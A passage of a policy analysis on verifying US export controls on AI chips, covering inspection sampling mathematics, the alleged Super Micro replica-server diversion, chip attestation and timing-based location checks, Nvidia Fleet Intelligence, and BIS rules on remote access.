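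Smugglers would not register their sales, so in the Gigabyte case the register would most likely still have listed the Malaysian customer as the owner. But BIS could then have required that customer to produce the rack or explain its absence. To be useful for inspections, the register would also have to link each chip to its server and include chips already sold.

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would have allowed but not required the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current end user of each exported chip product. The department could have made licence holders supply this information. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a product had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

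Huizenga's June 2026 version begins instead with an assessment of possible security mechanisms. Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland reported on 4 December, so it was unclear whether it still included the power to keep a register.

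## How many chips or sites must an inspector sample?

A verifier with a list of what should be on site must still decide how much of it to check. Opening or querying every server at a large site takes too long, so inspectors usually examine a sample. A laboratory can test a few H200s to learn about a whole batch, but an inspector who finds one server in place learns almost nothing about whether the next one is there. The sample therefore has to be large enough to have a good chance of including an irregular server.

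### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose the list has 1,000 servers, and the operator has removed 20 of them or put something else in their place. The inspector picks serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those servers. The inspector samples from the list rather than from the racks because a sample from the racks could include a dummy but never a missing server.

It is easiest to start with the chance of missing all 20. The first pick is a good server with probability 980/1,000. If it is, 979 good servers remain among 999, so the second pick is good with probability 979/999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions for all the picks gives the chance of missing every irregular server. For a sample of n from a list of N with d irregular entries, the detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one, is:

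P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

This is the exact, or hypergeometric, form, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a sample of 30, it gives a 46 percent chance of detection, so an operator who had sold 20 servers would pass more than half the time.

Usually the inspector starts with the detection probability and wants to know the sample size. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states have not diverted nuclear material, uses an approximation for this. Each irregular server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If the escapes were independent of each other, all d servers would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing them all that the inspector is willing to accept, and solving for n gives:

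n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

*An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, gives the same formula for nuclear inspections. For 95 percent detection, β is 0.05. With 20 irregular servers among 1,000, the formula gives 1,000 × (1 − 0.8609), or 139.1, which the inspector rounds up to 140.

The exact answer is 138. The approximation gives a slightly larger sample because it ignores the fact that when one irregular server is outside the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the approximation never adds more than three items in any case relevant to nuclear inspections. Two extra servers hardly matter to a chip inspector, who can work out the approximate formula on a pocket calculator.

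### Rare irregularities need large samples

The required sample grows quickly as the irregular share shrinks. The table uses the exact form for a site with 1,000 servers.

| Irregular servers | Chance that a sample of 30 finds one | Sample needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 29 |
| 50 | 79% | 57 |
| 20 | 46% | 138 |
| 10 | 26% | 258 |
| 5 | 14% | 450 |
| 1 | 3% | 950 |

At first, each halving of the number of irregular servers roughly doubles the sample needed to find one. If only one server is irregular, the inspector has to check almost the whole site to be 95 percent sure of finding it. Similarly, plant-health inspectors who sample 20 units from a lot of 1,000 can be 95 percent confident of detecting an infestation only if it affects at least 14 percent of the lot, according to tables from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO).

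If the irregular share stays the same, the size of the stock has little effect on the sample needed. With one percent irregular, an inspector who wants 95 percent confidence of finding at least one irregular server must check 258 at a site of 1,000 and about 300 in a stock of a million. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a Center for a New American Security working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, relies on this to estimate how many chips BIS would have to inspect to be 90 percent confident of noticing if smugglers had taken 10,000 out of a million. When the sample is a tiny part of the stock, the number is ln(β) / ln(1 − d/N), where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion and d/N is the irregular share. Here it comes to 229.

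Someone has to choose d before doing any of these calculations. Nuclear inspectors base it on the quantity of material that would matter. Fist and Grunewald likewise chose 10,000 chips because a large AI training cluster needs about that many. That figure now looks low, since CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. A single delivery has no such natural threshold. If BIS wants an auditor to notice 20 missing servers, it has to specify that in the audit plan, because an auditor who is paid per visit will otherwise prefer a d that makes the sample small.

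The formulas also assume that inspectors recognise every irregular server they examine. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how to find nuclear warheads in orbit, shows that the chance of recognition multiplies the sampled fraction. If inspectors recognise only half the dummy servers they examine, a sample of 140 is equivalent to a sample of 70 with perfect recognition. The detection probability in the example falls from 95 percent to 77 percent, and restoring it takes about 280 servers. For nuclear inspections, Lu and colleagues suggest a more efficient method, with quick measurements on many items and more sensitive ones on a smaller number. Similarly, a chip inspector could read labels on several hundred servers and request attestation from the chips in some of them.

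Sampling whole racks is less effective than sampling individual servers when the irregular servers are grouped together. Suppose the 1,000 servers stand in 125 racks of eight, and the 20 irregular ones fill two racks and half of a third. An inspector who checks every server in 18 randomly chosen racks examines 144 servers but has only a 38 percent chance of finding an irregular one. Picking 144 individual servers at random would give a 96 percent chance. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, has a separate method for pests that cluster in this way. Treating units of different sizes as equal also causes errors. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that the IAEA formula assumes all items contain the same amount of material, which is rarely quite true.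 At a data centre, an eight-chip server and a 72-chip rack should not count as equal entries on the list.

### From servers to sites

Grunewald and Onni Aarne estimate that if auditors visit larger sites more often, about 70 site inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year.

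A simple model reproduces the estimate. Suppose the auditors choose each site at random, with probability proportional to its number of chips, and that a visit always reveals a missing chip. They would make 420 inspections in six months. A site with s of the million chips would go unvisited with probability (1 − s/1,000,000)^420, which falls to 5 percent when s is about 7,100. The estimate therefore fits a stock spread over roughly 140 sites of that size. If the auditors instead visited sites in rotation, 420 visits would cover 95 percent of about 440 equal sites. But rotation is predictable, and an operator visited in January would know that no auditor would return before July.

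Under random selection, the site with 1,000 eight-chip servers would have a 97 percent chance of a visit within six months. A site with 800 chips would have 29 percent, and one with a single 72-chip rack, like the one Gigabyte sold to its Malaysian customer, would have 3 percent. Smugglers don't pick chips at random, and if they prefer small buyers served by small resellers, the chance of catching them is much lower than 95 percent. If the whole stock were at 800-chip sites, giving each site a 95 percent chance of a visit within six months would take about 620 inspections a month.

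The model's other condition is just as demanding. Grunewald describes a visit in which the auditor checks that the number of servers matches expectations and then picks a few for closer inspection. The count would reveal missing servers, but only the closer inspection would reveal replacements. If each visit to the 1,000-server site examined 30 servers and the operator had replaced 20, the chance of detecting a replacement within six months would be about 79 percent. If the operator had replaced only one, the chance would be about 10 percent.

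Seventy inspections a month make 840 a year, more than half the number of end-use checks BIS now carries out across all controlled products. The funding comes to just under $3,000 per inspection. CNAS put the yearly cost of a government employee at $300,000, including overhead. At about 220 working days a year, that is about $1,360 a day, so $3,000 pays for a little over two days of one person's time. An inspector who lived nearby could spend half a day on documents, a day at the site and half a day on the report, with about $250 left for transport.

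A $3,000 budget would not pay for an international flight or a second inspector. CNAS allows up to ten minutes to examine a chip that has already arrived at a government office. At that speed, 140 servers would take 23 hours, and opening a server in a working data centre probably takes longer, so $3,000 would pay for something like the 30-server visit. Two inspectors who each spent four days on a job, including travel and paperwork, would cost about $11,000 before flights and hotels.

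Grunewald calls the $2.5 million an upper bound because he expects auditors to compete to find cheaper methods, but it looks more like a lower bound for visits thorough enough to find 20 replaced servers. His broader argument still holds, because the cost remains small relative to the chips' purchase value. He puts the cost at 0.005 percent of that value, which implies about $50 billion for a million chips. Even at $15,000 per inspection, the programme would cost $12.6 million a year, or 0.025 percent. The harder problem is probably finding enough people who can tell a working B300 from a good imitation.

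### Selection by judgement

Between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments for post-shipment checks out of 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one in 14,600, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Officers never carried out at least 23 of the checks. Even so small a fraction can be informative if the sample is random, but BIS does not choose its checks at random. If it had drawn 642 shipments at random and found all of them in order, it could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.5 percent of the exports were irregular.

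The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer little about unchecked shipments from a run of clean results, because its specialists pick shipments that seem risky. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), on exports that might reach Russia and Belarus, found that most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One looked at transactions from the previous 12 months, and another went back five years. BIS still has reason to target, because good judgement can find more violations than random selection. An auditor could visit suspicious sites often and give every other site a known chance of a visit.

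### When the host can prepare

The detection probabilities above are wrong if the host influences the sample. An operator who chooses which 140 servers to show will show 140 good ones, and the inspector learns nothing about the other 860. The same problem arises, less obviously, when a technician says a selected rack is under maintenance and offers the one beside it.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a method for randomly sampling private datasets that chip auditors could adapt. The data holder registers a cryptographic fingerprint of every item with several independent organisations, so it can't change the list later. A few seconds later, a public network publishes a random value that nobody could have predicted, which determines the items the holder must reveal. If the items were serial numbers, BIS could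 later confirm that the auditor had inspected the servers the value selected.

The protocol must also stop a holder from drawing several samples and submitting the one it likes best. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a holder with ten bad items among 1,000 has a 35 percent chance of passing a sample of 100. If it can secretly make five draws and submit the best, its chance rises to 88 percent. Karamuk and colleagues also count any selected item that the holder fails to produce as a failure, and an auditor should do the same for a server behind a locked door. Such cases are common enough to matter. BIS rated 94 of 676 checks relating to Russia or Belarus "unverified", a rating for checks that officers cannot complete, for example because the recipient refuses to cooperate.

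Advance notice gives the host time to fix or hide problems. Before an end-use check, BIS specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both. British licence holders get even more warning. According to *Compliance visits explained*, inspectors agree the date with them far in advance and send a questionnaire to complete before the visit. Advance notice may do little harm when the inspector is reviewing a company's procedures, but an operator with 20 missing servers could use the time to borrow 20 others to show the inspector.

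Telling an operator which servers will be checked does more damage than telling it the date of the visit. An operator who knows only the date has to bring back all 20 missing servers, worth about $20 million at the grey-market price reported in April. A sample of 30 will include 0.6 of the missing servers on average, so an operator who knows the serial numbers in advance will usually need to bring back no more than one or two. The inspector should therefore draw the sample after arriving. Avellar and Grunewald allow for unannounced inspections, but they also want the company to upload its inventory and the names of its guides before each visit, which would reveal that an inspector is coming. Operators could instead file those documents every few months, whether or not a visit is planned.

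Even an unannounced visit to one site can mislead if the operator has another. A company approved to hold 1,000 servers at each of two sites might own only 1,000 and truck them between inspections, so that inspectors find a full data centre at both. Visiting both sites on the same day prevents this but requires a second team.

No sample, however large, covers a site that is missing from the list. Karamuk and colleagues note that sampling data can likewise show that the listed items are sound, but not that the holder listed everything. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly to its reliance on routine inspections of known facilities. Afterwards the agency began to plan its inspections around everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. If half of all diverted chips went to unlisted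 buyers, a plan with a 95 percent detection rate at listed sites would catch less than half of the diversion. Inspectors have to find the missing sites through customs data and investigations of resellers.

### Random return requests

BIS could have owners send in chips for inspection instead of sending inspectors to the site. Under the scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS or an accredited auditor would draw serial numbers at random from a central register and tell each owner to send in the chip with that number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, using a carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS. Staff there would compare the chip's identifiers with the records, look for tampering and send the chip back. If a chip was late, missing or altered, BIS would investigate or visit the site.

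The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. CNAS, which proposed the scheme in 2023, expected shipping a chip out of China in time to be impractical or easy to detect from the carrier's records. That seems optimistic for 48 hours. Someone could fly from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur with a chip in hand luggage and send it from a local DHL counter the next morning. A 24-hour limit would be harder to beat, but honest owners would miss it more often, especially where one company owns the chips and another runs the building.

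Inspections would probably cause owners little disruption. CNAS calculated that BIS would need to inspect one chip in every 2,000 each year to have 90 percent confidence, within any six months, that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips. It assumed that data centres replaced about 100 of every 2,000 chips a year because of failures. The later study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications found that only nine failed, so inspections would add about one swap for every nine that owners already make. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve to owners without spares.

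The scheme is cheap per chip only on a large scale. CNAS put shipping and handling at about $200 per chip, but it also budgeted for three central staff, one person in each of 30 offices, scanners and a stock of spare chips. For 500 inspections a year, the total is about $10.9 million, or nearly $22,000 per chip. For 5,000 it is $11.8 million, or about $2,400 per chip, which is close to Grunewald's figure for visiting a whole site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, which would avoid most of the fixed cost. CNAS thought BIS could run a pilot for less than $1 million by using its existing staff.

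BIS also inspects far fewer chips through return requests than through a site visit, so the requests are poor at finding small diversions. To have a 95 percent chance of requesting at least one of the 320 chips in the Malaysian buyer's 40 missing servers, BIS would have to recall about 9,400 chips from a stock of a million. If it already suspected that buyer, it could get about the same chance by recalling 75 of the 8,000 chips on the licence.

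## How can substituted or relocated servers be detected?

A well-chosen sample is no use if the inspector mistakes an imitation for a real server. Federal prosecutors in New York allege this kind of deception in United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun. In March 2026 they charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the server builder Super Micro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor.

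### The replica servers

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide the servers' absence.

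Super Micro's auditors inspected Company-1's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department followed in December. Before the Commerce visit, prosecutors say, Sun and a broker took some of the replicas from the August inspection, changed the labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this. The Justice Department calls the relabeling an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it fooled the officers.

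As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports an allegation that one auditor was away being entertained at Company-1's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

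Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

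According to prosecutors, the inspectors had boxes, labels, serial numbers, documents and the word of the people who showed them round, all of which Company-1 or its associates controlled. The box count and the serial numbers on the labels would both have matched the invoices.

### Checking the people and switching on the servers

An inspector can start by checking who will represent the company. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can compare them with the people who turn up. The inspector should confirm the names and credentials with each person's employer, using contact details from a public register instead of the company's paperwork. A call to the law firm would have exposed someone posing as an assistant there.

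The same approach works for leases. The $2.5 billion would buy about 9,500 servers at $264,108 each, the unit price in the Shanghai Kezhan shipment. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation draws roughly 10 kW at full load, so running them all would take about 95 MW, before cooling. The estimate is rough, because newer servers cost more and draw more power. Still, few buildings have a power supply that large, and a landlord or electricity company could confirm whether Company-1 had one without an inspector visiting the servers.

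Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors at the site to check the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. The second check exposes non-working replicas. If 900 of the 1,000 machines at a site were such replicas, an inspector who switched on two at random would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The large samples described in the previous section are needed when an operator has replaced only a few servers.

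Boxed servers are harder to check, because a warehouse may lack a suitable power supply and an honest owner may object to unpacking a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The inspector could accompany the chosen servers to a data centre and start them there. If the owner has no data centre to take them to, that is also useful to know.

A server that starts might still contain the wrong chips, so the inspector next queries the chips and compares the results with the builder's assembly record. The operator controls the server's software and could alter it to display whatever the record contains, but starting the server from the inspector's own disk removes most of this risk. The inspector can also run a short calculation, like the laboratory's speed test, because an older or cheaper chip with a false name will run it too slowly.

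### Attestation

Attestation makes it very difficult to lie about a chip's identity, because the reply depends on a secret that the operator doesn't have. It works in four steps:

1. **Key.** During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key, which stays inside the chip. The maker also signs a certificate that links the chip to a matching public key, which anyone may see.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before.
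3. **Signed reply.** The chip measures its own firmware and uses the secret key to sign the measurements together with the random number.
4. **Certificate check.** The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that the certificate leads back to the maker and that the maker hasn't cancelled it. It then compares the measurements with the values for genuine, unaltered firmware.

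The chip signs the random number r and the measurements m with its secret key sk, then returns m and the signature s = Sign(sk, r, m). The verifier accepts only if s is valid for that r and m under the chip's public key. An old recording fails because its signature covers a different r. Copying the sticker from a real server also fails, since the sticker doesn't contain the key.

A valid reply proves that a genuine chip, with a known identity and approved firmware, answered this challenge. It covers only that chip, so the inspector has to challenge all eight in a server to verify them all. It doesn't reveal who owns or uses the chip, and on its own it doesn't prove that the chip is in the room. A machine in a Malaysian rack could pass the challenge over the internet to a real chip in Shanghai and return a valid reply. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network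 before sending the challenge, or check for it by timing the reply.

Because each chip has its own key, attestation also exposes an operator who moves the same 1,000 eight-chip servers between two sites that should each hold 1,000. If an auditor challenges every chip at both sites within the same minute, the operator needs 16,000 different keys but has only 8,000. The auditor would not need a second inspection team, as long as timing or a trusted person at each site shows where the replies come from.

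Verifiers also depend on the manufacturer. Other companies can check replies from Nvidia chips, as Intel does through one of its services. But according to Intel's documentation, even a verifier running on the customer's own premises needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status. A third-party auditor can therefore check the mathematics independently but still relies on Nvidia to identify which keys and firmware are genuine.

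### Timing the reply

Delay-based location verification adds a clock to attestation. The trusted server that times the signed reply is called a landmark, and the verifier has to know exactly where it is. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is:

distance ≤ 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to sign all make it look farther away than it is. A fast reply can therefore establish that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply leaves its location uncertain.

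Timing a chip's replies is also more reliable than looking up the country of its internet address. A chip in Shanghai can use a Malaysian address by sending its traffic through a computer in Malaysia. But Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip's reply to a landmark there would take at least 38 ms by fibre.

The required reply time depends on where the landmark is. The table uses approximate straight-line distances to the nearest point in mainland China or Hainan Island. The last column assumes signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum.

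| Landmark | Nearest point | Distance | Round trip that rules it out, fibre | Round trip that rules it out, vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,970 km | under 19.7 ms | under 13.1 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan | 1,880 km | under 18.8 ms | under 12.5 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | under 8.3 ms | under 5.5 ms |

A 10 ms reply to Kuala Lumpur rules out a location in China at either signal speed. The same reply to Bangkok doesn't, because southern Yunnan is within 1,000 km. The stricter column matters because radio links and hollow-core fibre, a newer kind of cable, carry signals at close to vacuum speed. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use dark fibre, which is installed but unused cable, to make a chip seem closer. This could mislead a verifier who estimated distance from ordinary internet delays, but the limits in the table would still hold because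 they already assume a straight cable with no equipment in between.

Smugglers can also delay a reply by sending it along a roundabout route. The delay can't make a distant chip look near, but it lets the owner blame a poor connection. Requiring the owner to prove that the chip is close enough deals with this, because a chip without that proof gets a visit. An attacker who took over a landmark could invent the timings, so Avellar and Grunewald propose dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be. The attacker would then have to control more than one landmark.

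Location checks based on response time work only if the chip signs its reply quickly. If signing takes 100 ms, the reply proves only that the chip is within 10,000 km of the landmark, which is too imprecise to tell Malaysia from China. Manufacturers would need to supply firmware that signs faster. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing it would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The lower figure equals Grunewald's estimate for a year of site inspections, but landmarks could check every connected chip daily. Researchers have already demonstrated a basic version of this check on Nvidia's H100.

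Timing is too coarse to confirm the address on a licence. Even with a 1 ms round trip, a server could be 100 km away, so an operator could move a rack to another building in the same city unnoticed. Timing is better at detecting whether a chip has gone to China, which is usually what US officials care about most.

Timing checks might have helped in the case of the Gigabyte rack. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for which the company has been developing location checks. If the Malaysian customer had been obliged to keep the rack responding to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, the rack could not have replied from Shanghai within the time limit. The customer could have switched it off, but then all 72 chips would have stopped responding. Chips also stop responding because of repairs, storage and network faults, so a missing response would justify an enquiry but not an accusation.

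### Inspection by video

Video is cheaper than sending an inspector abroad and doesn't need special firmware. Avellar and Grunewald rate it "medium" for effectiveness, below on-site visits. They distinguish fixed cameras, which film a room continuously, from live walkthroughs, in which an employee carries a camera wherever the auditor directs.

Fixed cameras at a data centre could record someone wheeling out a rack between visits, which a walkthrough would miss. Arms control inspectors have long used such cameras. The IAEA keeps them in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record any attempt to block it. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a forger would have to fake data from two kinds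 of sensor.

Finding suitable cameras is a practical obstacle. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald found one off-the-shelf model that holds a digital certificate proving which camera made a recording, but could not confirm that it also records its location and the time.

In a video walkthrough, the auditor relies mainly on surprise requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code, open a particular server or turn back to a rack they have just passed. These requests help against pre-recorded footage and AI-generated video, which can now replace a live feed. They are less effective against replicas, because a genuine live video of a replica still shows something that looks like a server. If the allegations are true, the pictures that Sun supplied to the absent auditor required no digital forgery.

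A better walkthrough would combine video with attestation. The auditor could choose a server, watch an employee unplug its network cables, and read out a random number for the server to sign. The signed reply would appear on a screen attached to the machine, and the auditor would verify the signature on a separate computer. A faked video feed could still hide a second connection, so the auditor should visit in person if the buyer seems suspicious.

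Auditors could also ask for past camera footage. Some of the prosecutors' clearest evidence came from recordings of Sun and the broker preparing the replicas. A licence could require the site to keep several months of recordings and hand them over on request. The operator could delete incriminating footage, but sending the auditor a copy as it is recorded would prevent that.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

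Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already performs some of these checks. It began in 2025 as an optional service for customers to monitor their chips. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that its location feature shows which country a chip is in. A small program on each server sends data about temperature, faults, power and firmware to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer sees its whole inventory. Anyone can inspect the program's source code.

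Fleet Intelligence covers three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin (NVIDIA, 2026). Integrity checks run daily or on demand. The lack of attestation for Hopper matters for export controls because two of the three chips named in the Super Micro indictment, the H100 and H200, are Hopper chips, while the third, the B200, is a Blackwell chip. For Hopper servers, including the H200s that the United States has approved for some Chinese buyers, Fleet Intelligence provides an inventory without cryptographic proof, so a dishonest operator with full control of the machine would have a better chance of feeding it false data.

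Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the software works out a chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has been developing a method that times replies to its own servers. This would be delay-based verification, with Nvidia running the landmarks. To judge how reliable it is, outsiders would need to know the time limits, where the landmarks are and how slow replies are treated.

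The more than 100,000 chips covered so far are a small part of what Nvidia has sold. The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 for specialised foreign cloud companies seems well suited to them, because they keep their chips running and connected. It would do much less about a buyer like the alleged Company-1, which could leave its chips boxed in a warehouse. The announcement also does not cover resellers or companies that buy chips for their own use. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses.

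Some sellers have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, of the American server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if it helped customers in the region get approval. BIS could strengthen that incentive by considering a good reporting record in an applicant's favour when it reviews licence applications.

To find missing chips, BIS or an auditor would need to compare the chips reporting to Fleet Intelligence with sales records. In the Malaysian example, the licence covers 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips. If only 7,680 chips ever reported, the comparison would reveal the other 320, even if the buyer had staged 40 perfect replica servers. Nvidia knows which chips it has sold and which ones report, but the server builders often hold the records that link a chip to its final customer.

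Nvidia writes the program, receives the data, checks the signatures and supplies the reference values. The cryptography makes it hard for a customer to forge a reply, but Nvidia still decides what to do with a bad one, so its conflict of interest over reporting its own customers remains. If BIS or an accredited auditor received the signed replies, instead of a pass or fail from Nvidia, it could repeat most of the check. An auditor that also ran its own landmarks could repeat the timing measurements.

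### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering whether to require checks like these. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The text they quote would require chips to have "mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. That wording would allow delay-based checks but not require them.

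Huizenga's June version would also accept audits or company statements in place of timed signals, but these options would not all catch substitution equally well. An auditor who counts labelled boxes could accept a warehouse of replicas, whereas a timed, signed reply has to come from a real chip within range. But an auditor can inspect servers still in storage, which never reply to a landmark. BIS could combine the two by requiring a timed reply from every installed chip and a visit to any that has not replied for more than, say, a month.

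As of 5 December 2026, Congress had not yet passed the annual defence act, which was due to include the bill. If Congress kept the June timetable and the president signed the act that month, the Commerce Department could take until December 2027 to issue its final rule.

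## What can an inspector certify about how the chips are used?

A timed reply can show that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, but the person using it may be in Shanghai. The law firm WilmerHale's alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting it, without receiving any hardware or software. To certify use, an inspector has to find out who runs programs on the chips and for what purpose.

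### Why a visit reveals so little

An inspector in a data centre sees racks, cables and status lights. With the operator's help, the inspector can also list the jobs running at that moment, but the customer names the jobs and could call a weapons simulation "test_07".

Inspecting the hardware doesn't reveal its use either, because the same chips do permitted and forbidden work. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, whether the text is customer-service transcripts or intercepted messages, and developers would probably use the same free software for both. One model may also serve both purposes. A company could train a model in Malaysia for an innocent reason, copy the file out of the building and sell it to an army a year later.

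Jobs also come and go much faster than servers. If someone removes a server on Monday, an inspector can still notice the gap on Friday, but a job that ended on Monday leaves only whatever records the operator kept. If a data centre serves a forbidden customer for 20 hours in a 30-day month, an inspector who arrives at a random moment has a 2.8 percent chance of finding the job running, and would still have to recognise it. Examining more servers that day would not improve that chance much. Evidence of use therefore has to come from records that cover the whole month, and the operator keeps most of them.

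### Statements under the January rule

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China requires an independent laboratory to certify the chips' specifications, but the exporter and the recipient supply all the evidence about use. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no prohibited party will have remote access to them.

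For the rest, the exporter depends on the company receiving the chips. It must give the government a description of that company's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and a list of the intended cloud customers located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. An exporter selling H200s to a Chinese cloud company would get this list from the cloud company. It could compare the names with government lists of restricted parties, but it would have little chance of noticing that a name was missing.

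If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify two promises. The first is that the recipient will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The second promise is that the recipient will not give prohibited parties remote access to anything trained on the chips. Both promises concern future conduct, so an exporter can only confirm that the recipient made them.

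These statements still have some value, because a false one is itself a violation, which prosecutors could use if the chips turn up in a military laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security also promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It could send its own officers or ask an auditor for help, but it has not committed to either.

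### The November rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips after October 2022, but they could apparently rent them in neighbouring countries. National Law Review describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet this demand. The interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals through a new end-use control, section 744.24 of the export regulations.

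An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay under the limit and 758 exceed it. By National Law Review's figures, three racks like the one Gigabyte sold to its Malaysian customer would stay under the limit, and four would exceed it.

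The limit applies to combined access across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network, so splitting the chips between such buildings does not avoid it. The rule also covers indirect access. According to Holland & Knight, a licence may be necessary when, for example, the data centre's customer is a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one.

The rule covers chips already installed abroad because BIS treats a change to access above the limit as a transfer, even when the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), another law firm alert, notes that this applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centres already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to the companies concerned must obtain a licence by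 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

Commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users, are the one exemption. A system qualifies only if recommendation is its only purpose and it includes no model that generates text, images or software. BIS reviews all other applications case by case.

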